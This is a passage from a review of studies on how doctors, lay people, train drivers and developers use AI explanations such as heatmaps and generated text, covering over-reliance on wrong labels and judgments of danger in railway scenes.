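Another explanation is that experts used the sliders when a label looked wrong. The model would then have been right more often on the photographs where they left the sliders alone, so 82% agreement there might be reasonable. A better measure of over-reliance is how often they accepted wrong labels. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, we can estimate this from the overall accuracy and agreement. The experts accepted about 90% of the right labels and about half of the wrong ones. So even specialists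 seem to rely on the model too much, but without a comparison group that saw no explanations, we can't say that the explanations caused this.

In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a network that read the cards. Here, named concepts such as the total value of the player's hand did help. With the more accurate of two networks, people chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only its advice, 91.0% when they also saw the concepts, and 83.4% when they had sliders and heatmaps as well. With the less accurate network, adding sliders and heatmaps seemed to help slightly. Each group had 13 people, so these differences may be chance, but they don't support the idea that more explanation is generally better.

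### Separate features and the relations between them

Most of these experiments use features of a single object, such as a striped chest or a fox's ears. The scene classifier in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study uses whole objects, which works because a room with a bed is probably a bedroom. A list of objects is much less informative for railway scenes, where "person, rails, platform" fits both a man waiting for a train and a man standing in front of one.

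Adding more features to the list doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a concept bottleneck model for railway scenes detects whether a person is to the left or right of the track and whether they are walking left or right. Someone on the right who walks left is heading for the track, as is someone on the left who walks right, while the other two combinations lead away from it. No set of weights in a simple sum, like the one in the sparrow model, can label all four cases correctly, because walking left has to count towards danger when the person is on the right and against it when they are on the left.

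A developer could avoid this problem by making "walking towards the track" a separate concept. But then someone would have to label many pictures for it, and the network would have to learn a relation that may be about as hard to recognise as danger. Snippets have a similar weakness, because a crop that contains the person but not the rails can't show how the two are related.

These experiments directly tested only one relation, the position of the legs relative to the spine in Sixt and colleagues' animals. It was by far the most important feature for the network, but 54% of the people who saw concept images called it irrelevant. Everyone who saw the counterfactuals recognised that it mattered, because they could watch the legs move as the network's score changed. A similar explanation for a railway photograph would move the man step by step from the platform to the rails and show where the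 label changes.

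## Trials with doctors and other trained raters

In theory, explanations are most useful to people who know enough to judge the AI's reasons but not enough to judge the picture directly. Most lay people know too little about sparrows or dog breeds to judge the reasons. Doctors looking at images outside their own speciality are closer to having the right level of knowledge, and researchers can compare the doctors' answers with a reference diagnosis.

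### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested both groups with real classifiers in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). In the first experiment, 623 lay people had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the classifier labelled ten photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

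All participants saw the classifier's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same label, or a short text. The similar photographs are the closest thing here to a concept image, although they match the whole picture rather than a single concept. GPT-4V, an older vision-language model, wrote the text from the photograph and the classifier's label, so it couldn't report the classifier's real reasons. It was told to justify wrong labels as well as right ones.

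Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group:

| Shown with the photograph | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap as well | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs as well | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text as well | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

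Because there were only two possible answers, every change in accuracy was also a change in agreement with the AI. People who read the text agreed with right labels 13.4 points more often than they would have unaided, and with wrong labels 21.1 points more often. In all four groups, agreement rose more for wrong labels than for right ones, partly because people already agreed with most of the right labels, which left less room for an increase.

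A rough calculation suggests that the explanations did not help people tell right labels from wrong ones. If people's unaided accuracy was the same (69.7%) on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, d′, the measure of discrimination, is between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four groups. The groups differ in their tendency to accept labels, measured by c, which goes from −0.33 for the label alone to −0.50 for the text. If unaided accuracy was only 58% on the photographs the AI got wrong, d′ drops to about 0.7 but is just as similar across the groups.

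The text produced the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the label alone, it improved the result by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so its advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The heatmap changed the result by less than a point in each case. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, but when the AI was wrong, the result was significantly worse with the text than with the label alone (p = .035).

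People didn't seem to notice when the text was poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated low, people still gained about 12 points more from the text than from a heatmap and 9 more than from similar photographs. Believing a weak explanation did no harm in these cases, but it is dangerous when the label is wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text described the mole as asymmetric. The mole was asymmetric, and asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to object.

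### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of rashes and other skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. With every kind of explanation, wrong AI suggestions changed the doctors' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

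This may well be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. A doctor who first mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and then switches to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but is counted as wrong both times. To measure resistance, a researcher would need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

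Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty between moles and rashes. Participants counted as "deferential" if they were right only on pictures that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = .037). But this measure mixes resistance to the AI with skill at the task, because someone who ignored the AI completely would still be labelled deferential if they knew too little dermatology to diagnose any of the pictures it got wrong.

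The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Each person saw only two wrong labels. Someone who got such pictures right 60% of the time without any influence from the AI would get both wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

The doctors, by contrast, may have trusted the AI too little. With its help, they included the right diagnosis among their three in about 60% of cases, although the AI was right in nearly 80%. They must have left out at least about a quarter of its correct suggestions, even though including one would have left room for two other diagnoses.

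Explanations didn't fix this. The doctors' first diagnosis improved most with the label alone (25.8 points) and least with the text (17.7), though this difference could easily be chance (p = .27). The text did seem to help doctors recognize which of their diagnoses were likely to be wrong, which would let them ask for a second opinion on those. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text, compared with 0.08 without AI.

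### Showing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer and explanation first, then reconsidered with the AI's output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people (p = .65) and for doctors (p = .57).

Seeing the AI first seemed to increase the share of deferential participants, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not significant, and by 19 points among doctors who read the text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a vulnerability among the doctors. The concern is reasonable, but it relies on the same measure, and the overall accuracy results don't support a strong claim in either direction. Asking for the human judgement first is still sensible, because it takes little effort and records what the person thought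 before the AI could influence them.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the correctness of the advice from the correctness of the explanation, which most experiments do not do. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays, each shown with some information about the patient and one suggestion from a real classifier, such as "pneumonia", and said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

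Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically true on a scale from 1 to 7. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its diagnosis. An explanation can also describe a real shadow on the lung when the diagnosis is wrong, or a shadow that isn't there when the diagnosis is right.

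Over all 80 cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the text were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a largely true text, which made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

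Two features of the text probably contributed to this. The model wrote it after choosing the label, so the text always supported that label. The model had also learned to write from real radiology reports, so the text read like a note from a colleague. Kayser and colleagues suggest that its assertive, human-like tone led people to trust it too much, but the experiment didn't vary the tone, so it can't show how much the tone mattered. Participants rated the text as the most useful explanation, and believed the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made both sets of predictions.

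People were also less sensitive to the quality of the text than to the quality of the heatmaps, which may explain why adding a heatmap reduced over-reliance. Wrong suggestions tended to come with less correct explanations, so a person who doubted the label when the explanation was bad would catch some errors. Suppose the text mentions a shadow at the bottom of the left lung, but the heatmap is red over the right shoulder. The reader can see the conflict at once and has a reason to look at the lung again. With only the text, the reader has to search the X-ray for the shadow and may accept a vague feature that seems to match.

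This sensitivity also lowered accuracy in some cases, because the heatmap made people doubt correct labels. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who saw only the text were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw only the heatmap and 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw both.

The combination of text and heatmap was clearly best when right labels came with good explanations and wrong labels came with poor ones. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. But a doctor can't know in advance which cases these are. Kayser and colleagues also chose the cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. With a different classifier, the benefit would depend on how reliably its explanations get worse when its labels are wrong.

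### An obviously wrong heatmap

Heatmaps helped lay people most when a network relied on the wrong part of the picture, such as the snow behind a wolf. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a similar flaw in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

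Each clinician saw two cases without an AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI, and three with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a patient's age, rather than the lungs.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
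|---|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73% without an AI. Heatmaps reduced the accuracy lost to the biased AI by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points of extra harm to 7 points of benefit, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they did not fully protect the clinicians from the biased AI.

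Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and had expected clinicians who saw it to stop relying on the model. Most of the loss in accuracy came from a drop in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. Clinicians were following the model in diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, even though the highlighted images showed that it was using the wrong part of the body.

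The clinicians may not have known how to read the heatmap, or may not have been looking for this kind of flaw. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Lack of medical knowledge can't be the reason, since any doctor knows that pneumonia is in the lungs. The clinicians' task was also to diagnose a patient, not to assess a model. People guessing how a network tells huskies from wolves had to think about what it was using, but a busy clinician can ignore the heatmap and take only the prediction.

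The rater must therefore know the subject, understand that red over the bones means the model relied on them, and conclude that the prediction deserves less weight.

### When following the AI is always right

Annotations on X-rays seem more helpful in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 222 physicians diagnosed six chest X-rays that came with written advice. Some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (p = .042), and by 3.4 points among radiologists, which was not significant. On one difficult case, it seemed to help even the radiologists considerably.

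All the advice was correct, however, so accuracy would rise whether a mark helped doctors see the problem or only made them more likely to follow the advice. The non-radiologists also rated the advice slightly higher when it came with a mark, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, which fits either explanation. The experiment shows that marking the right place can help a non-specialist accept a correct diagnosis, but not whether the same mark would help that doctor reject a wrong one.

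For railway scenes, the result is most relevant to the "dangerous" label, which a highlight can help a rater confirm.

### Heatmaps on healthy eyes

A highlight can also lead doctors to see disease in a healthy patient. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten eye doctors graded photographs of the retina for diabetic damage on a five-step scale that starts at "none". They worked unaided, with the AI's scores for the five grades, or with the scores and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap improved accuracy for patients with the disease but lowered it for patients without it (p = .006).

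The only possible mistake on this scale for a healthy eye is to report disease that isn't there, so the doctors with heatmaps must have overdiagnosed some healthy patients. A likely reason is that a heatmap always highlights some part of the image, and a doctor who looks hard at a coloured patch may start to see damage in it.

Most of these extra errors were probably mild. When Sayres and colleagues counted only moderate or worse disease, the figures were close together:

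| | Diseased eyes found | Eyes below this level correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With the AI's scores | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With scores and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the scores. The small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but they show how extra false alarms can outnumber extra detections when most patients are healthy. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, going from the second row to the third would mean about one more diseased patient found and about five more false alarms. Railway photographs have a similar imbalance, since most people near tracks are just waiting on a platform.

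The scores may even have helped doctors correct the AI. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a retina with moderate disease for which the AI gave its highest score to "none". Two of the three doctors who worked without the AI also missed the disease. All three doctors who saw the AI's scores got it right, perhaps because the AI had also given some weight to "moderate". This is a single example that the researchers picked, but it shows how displaying uncertainty can prompt doctors to look again. A heatmap for the highest-scoring label would not have shown that the AI gave any weight to "moderate".

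### Specialists gain little from the explanation

Specialists need less help with the image, so an explanation should benefit them less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons always saw the heatmap last, after the other versions.

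*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. But Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that diagnoses were no more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

A newer experiment by the same group did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with an AI's prediction and later with a prediction explained by text and highlighted regions. The explanations used features that dermatologists look for. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for melanomas and for harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved,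 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, and the phase with explanations always came second, so some of the improvement could come from having a second look. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would show whether it did. Without that comparison, the result is compatible with either a small benefit from explanations written in the specialist's own terms or no benefit at all.

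In five datasets, including two on skin cancer and colonoscopy, Berger and colleagues also divided people into three groups by how accurate they were without the AI. The more skilled people were also more accurate with the AI's advice, but they were not systematically better at telling when to change their minds, or systematically more or less willing to do so. This suggests that experts do better mainly because they start with the right answer more often. That explanation is consistent with the small trial in which dermatology experts accepted about half of a model's wrong labels despite seeing its concepts.

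### From diagnoses to danger

The doctors in these trials saw the full image and answered a question about the patient, and the researchers compared their answers with a reference diagnosis. This comparison can show whether advice and explanations lead to better decisions, which the scores in the railway experiments with concept images cannot. However, a doctor may reach a diagnosis without looking at the explanation.

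It would be harder to establish whether a scene is dangerous than whether a patient has melanoma, which a laboratory can confirm from a tissue sample. But some of the medical studies also took their correct answers from expert judgement. Three radiologists decided which X-ray advice was correct, and a panel of eye specialists debated each disputed retinal case until they agreed. A railway company could have a panel label photographs in the same way, as long as it specified the train's speed and whatever else the photograph doesn't show. Doctors often have information that isn't in the image too. Jabbour's clinicians, for example, had the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

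Lay people may over-rely on an AI less when judging railway scenes than they did when diagnosing moles, because nearly everyone can see that a man is standing between the rails, while few people can recognise a melanoma after a short lesson. A lay person looking at a railway photograph is more like a doctor looking at a mole, with an opinion to compare with the AI's. This advantage may be smaller in subtle cases, such as judging whether someone near the track has noticed the train, where lay people may lack a train driver's knowledge of what to look for.

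The medical results on false alarms seem likely to apply to railway images too. Heatmaps made doctors see disease in healthy eyes, and they could make a rater see danger in a person waiting safely on a platform. Written explanations might cause more missed hazards than heatmaps do. A rater who reads "The person is standing well clear of the track" may take it as an observation and not check the distance.

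The available time also differs. Kayser's participants spent an average of 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with both text and heatmap. A safety assessor reviewing stored photographs has time for the extra seconds, but someone supervising a moving train doesn't, so a benefit that depends on comparing a text with a heatmap and then with the image would probably disappear.

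Berger and colleagues tested another option, in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. On the dermatologists' data, this was 3 percentage points more accurate than giving them the AI's advice with explanations. Across ten datasets where the advice came without explanations, it was also more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong. The second person chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people who already had the right answer gave it up. For railway scenes, where missing a person is far worse than a false alarm, a company could treat a scene as dangerous whenever either the rater or the AI classifies it as dangerous, and accept the additional stops.

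## Interviews and observation of train drivers and AI developers

A train that stopped for everyone near the tracks would make little progress, so drivers constantly have to decide who is in danger. Experiments with novices can't show how drivers decide this. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, novices' scores depended heavily on a person's position relative to the tracks. When Müller and Schmidt interviewed 33 train drivers with 1 to 45 years of experience, the drivers talked about much more than position.

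Each driver saw 15 still images from the perspective of a train, such as a busy platform, a child walking beside the tracks with a parent, and a pram on the rails. They rated the danger from 1 to 10, explained the rating, and said what would make the situation less or more dangerous. Müller and Schmidt chose still images so that drivers would have to say which information about movement they were missing. The drivers made 11,741 relevant statements, or almost 24 per driver and image:

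| Subject | Share of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People: who they are | 9.6% | A child, a track worker |
| People: what they perceive, know or intend | 7.1% | The person can't hear the train |
| People: location | 6.9% | Behind the safety line |
| People: movement | 5.9% | Walking towards the tracks |
| People: actions | 5.2% | Waiting for a train |
| People: appearance and posture | 4.9% | Back turned to the train |
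| Objects and animals | 18.5% | The tree is small |
| Train operation | 13.6% | The train's speed |
| Infrastructure | 9.9% | The platform is narrow |
| Light, weather and surroundings | 7.4% | It is raining |
| Safety measures | 7.2% | There are no barriers |
| Consequences of a collision | 3.4% | The train might derail |

Drivers mentioned what people might be thinking roughly as often as where those people were. The drivers inferred this from visible cues. A person with their back to the train had probably not noticed it, and someone in a safety vest probably knew the railway and wanted to be seen. A hood could mean that a person wouldn't notice the train, but a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers suspect suicidal intentions.

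The image that prompted the most statements about intentions showed a pram but no person. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," one driver said, and expected her to appear and try to save it. A highlighted image could mark the pram and a concept image could show other prams, but neither could show the danger to someone who isn't in the picture.

Drivers also relied on knowledge that isn't in a photograph. Several said they would normally know the history of a tree leaning towards the tracks, and wouldn't worry if it had been leaning for months. A person alone on a platform is normal if a passenger train is due, but more suspicious if not. Simple rules fail for similar reasons. A car on a level crossing may be less of a problem than one still approaching, because the first will be gone by the time the train arrives. The image with the most people, the busy platform, had the lowest average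 rating, 1.9.

Müller and Schmidt doubt that an AI could learn all this from labelled pictures, because a picture can't show that a person is unable to see the train. This objection applies best to older classifiers. Vision-language models also learn from text, and the best of them performed almost as well as individual people in Vasileva's dashcam test. But even these models would need someone to supply the leaning tree's history.

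The interviews revealed cues that the railway experiments hadn't varied, such as the weather or whether a person is wearing a hood. The interviews are less useful for ranking these cues. Some drivers didn't repeat the train's speed for every image, probably because it always matters. Others may have said that a person "could walk towards the tracks" only because the interviewer had asked what would make the scene more dangerous. Interviews also can't show whether drivers use these cues at full speed, or whether using them makes their judgements more accurate.

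### When drivers disagree about danger

Müller and Schmidt report the average rating for each image but not the spread, so it is hard to say how much the drivers disagreed. The average of 7.9 for a person walking between the rails, for example, could mean that nearly everyone chose 7, 8 or 9, or that most chose 10 and some chose 1.

In their explanations, the drivers disagreed about a small yellow object on a rail in one image. Some thought it was a brake shoe, which could derail the train. One thought it was a detonator, a small charge that warns drivers of a hazard ahead, and expected to find a broken-down train further along. Some drivers considered only the risk to their own train, while others included other trains.

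The drivers also used different meanings of "danger" for people and objects. For objects, they considered both how likely a collision was and how bad it would be, but for people they considered only how likely it was, perhaps because such collisions are almost always fatal. The drivers also rated how ambiguous each scene was, but these ratings were unusable because some drivers rated whether they knew what was happening, others rated whether they knew how to react, and many switched between the two.

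Many railway scenes have no single standard for a correct label. One image shows a person in a hood standing alone at the end of a platform and staring at the tracks. Its average rating was only 2.2, but a driver who suspects a suicide attempt has good reason to call it dangerous. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew and Sastuba, 2025), a collection of railway pictures for training AI to detect people, excludes suicidal intent from safety. If a researcher based the true labels on such a rule, a driver who rejected "not dangerous" would be marked wrong even after interpreting the scene correctly.

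Developers can choose a standard, but the choice affects which systems look good. safe.trAIn (2025), a project on driverless regional trains, aims for a system that is "overall as good as driver" and translates this into a failure rate of 1%. It measures failures through recall:

recall = hazards detected / (hazards detected + hazards missed)

If 1,000 test scenes contain a hazard, the system may miss ten. Somebody has to decide which scenes contain a hazard, and drivers may disagree about that. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that labelled every scene hazardous would score 100%. The standard therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

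If a panel of drivers labels the scenes for a test of explanations, researchers should record how each vote split. If 19 of 20 drivers call a scene dangerous, a rater who accepts "not dangerous" has probably made a mistake. If the drivers split 11 to 9, researchers can learn very little from that answer about the rater or the explanation.

### Looking at the same car and seeing different risks

People can look at the same things and still disagree about how dangerous a situation is. Lorenz, Hilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Sampling Behavior Does not Explain Risk Perception*, showed 27 people with driving licences eight 35-second dashcam clips of city traffic. Participants wore a virtual reality headset that tracked their eyes, and they turned a knob to rate the risk from 0 to 100 while they watched.

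Some people's median rating was 0, while others' was close to 50. Lorenz and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100. They then trained a program to predict each person's ratings from the other participants' data, using the traffic in the clip, the person's age and how often they drove. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.4 points, compared with 25.1 for always guessing the average rating. Adding information about what the person was looking at didn't help, as the error was then 19.8 points.

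Two scenes suggest why. When a car illegally overtook on the right, nearly everyone watched it, and their ratings rose and became more similar. In a one-lane construction zone, most people watched the car in front, but their ratings still differed widely. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that people notice the same things but differ in how they interpret them and what they expect to happen next.

However, the program's measure of gaze was rough. It recorded how long someone had looked at cars in general, but not which car they had looked at, so a glance at a parked car counted the same as a glance at the one overtaking. A more detailed measure might have predicted the ratings better. The study also had few participants and scenes.

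Gaze differs from a heatmap because people can look at a car without it affecting their rating. But a red patch on the car in the construction zone wouldn't show how the AI had interpreted that car's behaviour either.

More driving experience didn't make the ratings easier to predict. Lorenz and colleagues divided the participants into two groups by age and how often they drove. The average prediction error was 22.0 points for the more experienced group and 17.0 for the other. Part of this gap is because the experienced group's ratings varied more, and the participants were ordinary motorists, not professionals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experts will agree about danger.

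### How developers look for faults

Developers usually look at heatmaps to find faults in a model, not to judge a single label. In experiments, heatmaps were most useful for revealing that a network relied on the background. Observing developers shows whether they find such faults when they choose for themselves where to look.

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 people with machine learning experience examine a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had planted faults in the classifier by choosing its training pictures. For example, all the training pictures of Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and no others did. Participants had an hour with a tool that showed heatmaps, a table of which species the classifier confused, and lists of named features, such as "cactus", that often appeared in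 the highlighted areas.

Participants typically started with a pair of species that the network confused, looked at a few heatmaps, and formed a hypothesis about the cause. Some then checked it against more pictures or the feature lists. In one case, the network had labelled an American goldfinch, which is yellow, as a pine grosbeak. Participants needed both kinds of explanation to work out why. The lists showed that the network recognised pine grosbeaks by the colour red, and the heatmap and photograph showed that the lighting had made part of this picture look red.

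On average, participants found 3.5 faults and suitable ways to fix them, and some found seven. They might have found fewer without help, because the researchers pointed out four specific failures after participants had explored on their own. The study also had no group without explanations, so it shows how people can find faults with such a tool, but not how many of those faults they found because of the explanations.

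Most participants concentrated on wrong labels and didn't consider that the AI could give a correct label for a bad reason until the researchers prompted them. Some discovered such cases by accident, because the tool showed heatmaps for correctly labelled pictures next to those for the mistakes. Others assumed that anything highlighted in a correctly labelled picture must be a good feature. Only two participants asked how the heatmaps were made.

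Some participants also formed a hypothesis from very few pictures and never checked it. One decided that the network relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped without working out which colours were the problem or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. This example comes from only one person, so the study can't show how common it is to stop after the first plausible problem.

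Knowledge of the subject mattered too. The network had learned that pine grosbeaks are red, but only the males are, and the females are yellow. The tool included a page of expert information about each species, but two participants who had correctly diagnosed a problem with woodpeckers didn't consult it for grosbeaks and missed this fault. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how train drivers think might not realise that a network should take into account whether a person is facing the train.

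### Why developers check so few heatmaps

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five professional developers, which suggest that lack of time is part of the problem. One developer said he would like to check every heatmap but usually manages only some of the misclassified pictures. Another, whose classifier has more than 4,000 categories, checks only a few major ones. A third compared judging a model by selected heatmaps to "cherry picking", because nobody can tell whether a few odd examples are a pattern or noise.

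A developer who checks only a few heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut. If a network uses a shortcut in 5% of its decisions, a developer who checks ten random heatmaps has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no example of it. With 60 heatmaps, the chance falls to about 5%. Checking only misclassified pictures doesn't solve this, because a shortcut that usually gives the right label will rarely appear among them.

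Finding a fault in a model doesn't always help developers fix it. One developer said that the heatmaps for his model's mistakes were "totally unreasonable", but that he couldn't tell from them what to change.

Sun and colleagues built a tool called DeepFuse to help with these problems. It sorts pictures by the kinds of object in the highlighted area, so that a developer can review many at once, mark unreasonable highlights and draw better ones. The tool then retrains the network to give the right labels and highlight the corrected areas.

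Twelve developers tested DeepFuse on a network that classified people in photographs as men or women. Sun and colleagues had added a green star to a third of the men's training pictures. In the pictures the developers reviewed, only women had stars, and the network mistook 77.6% of them for men. All 12 improved the network. But the researchers had told them about misplaced attention beforehand, so this doesn't show they would have looked for it unprompted.

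DeepFuse would be less useful for judging danger. It treats highlights as reasonable if they cover objects that the developer has declared relevant. In railway scenes, people would always be relevant, so a highlight on a person would count as reasonable even when the label was wrong.

### The missing study of safety auditors

Developers look for faults to fix, but a safety auditor has to decide whether a finished system is good enough to use. There seems to be no published study in which safety auditors or operators rate the explanations of a danger classifier in actual use. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues note in *Faulty or Ready?* that little is known even about how developers search for failures in practice.

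The XRAISE project is about safety assessment, but novices rated its concept images, and its train drivers judged scenes without seeing an AI's decisions. Auditors might be more careful than either group, since they can ask for further tests before approving a system. Professional knowledge alone may not be enough to spot an AI's mistakes, as clinicians often followed a biased AI even when its heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the body.
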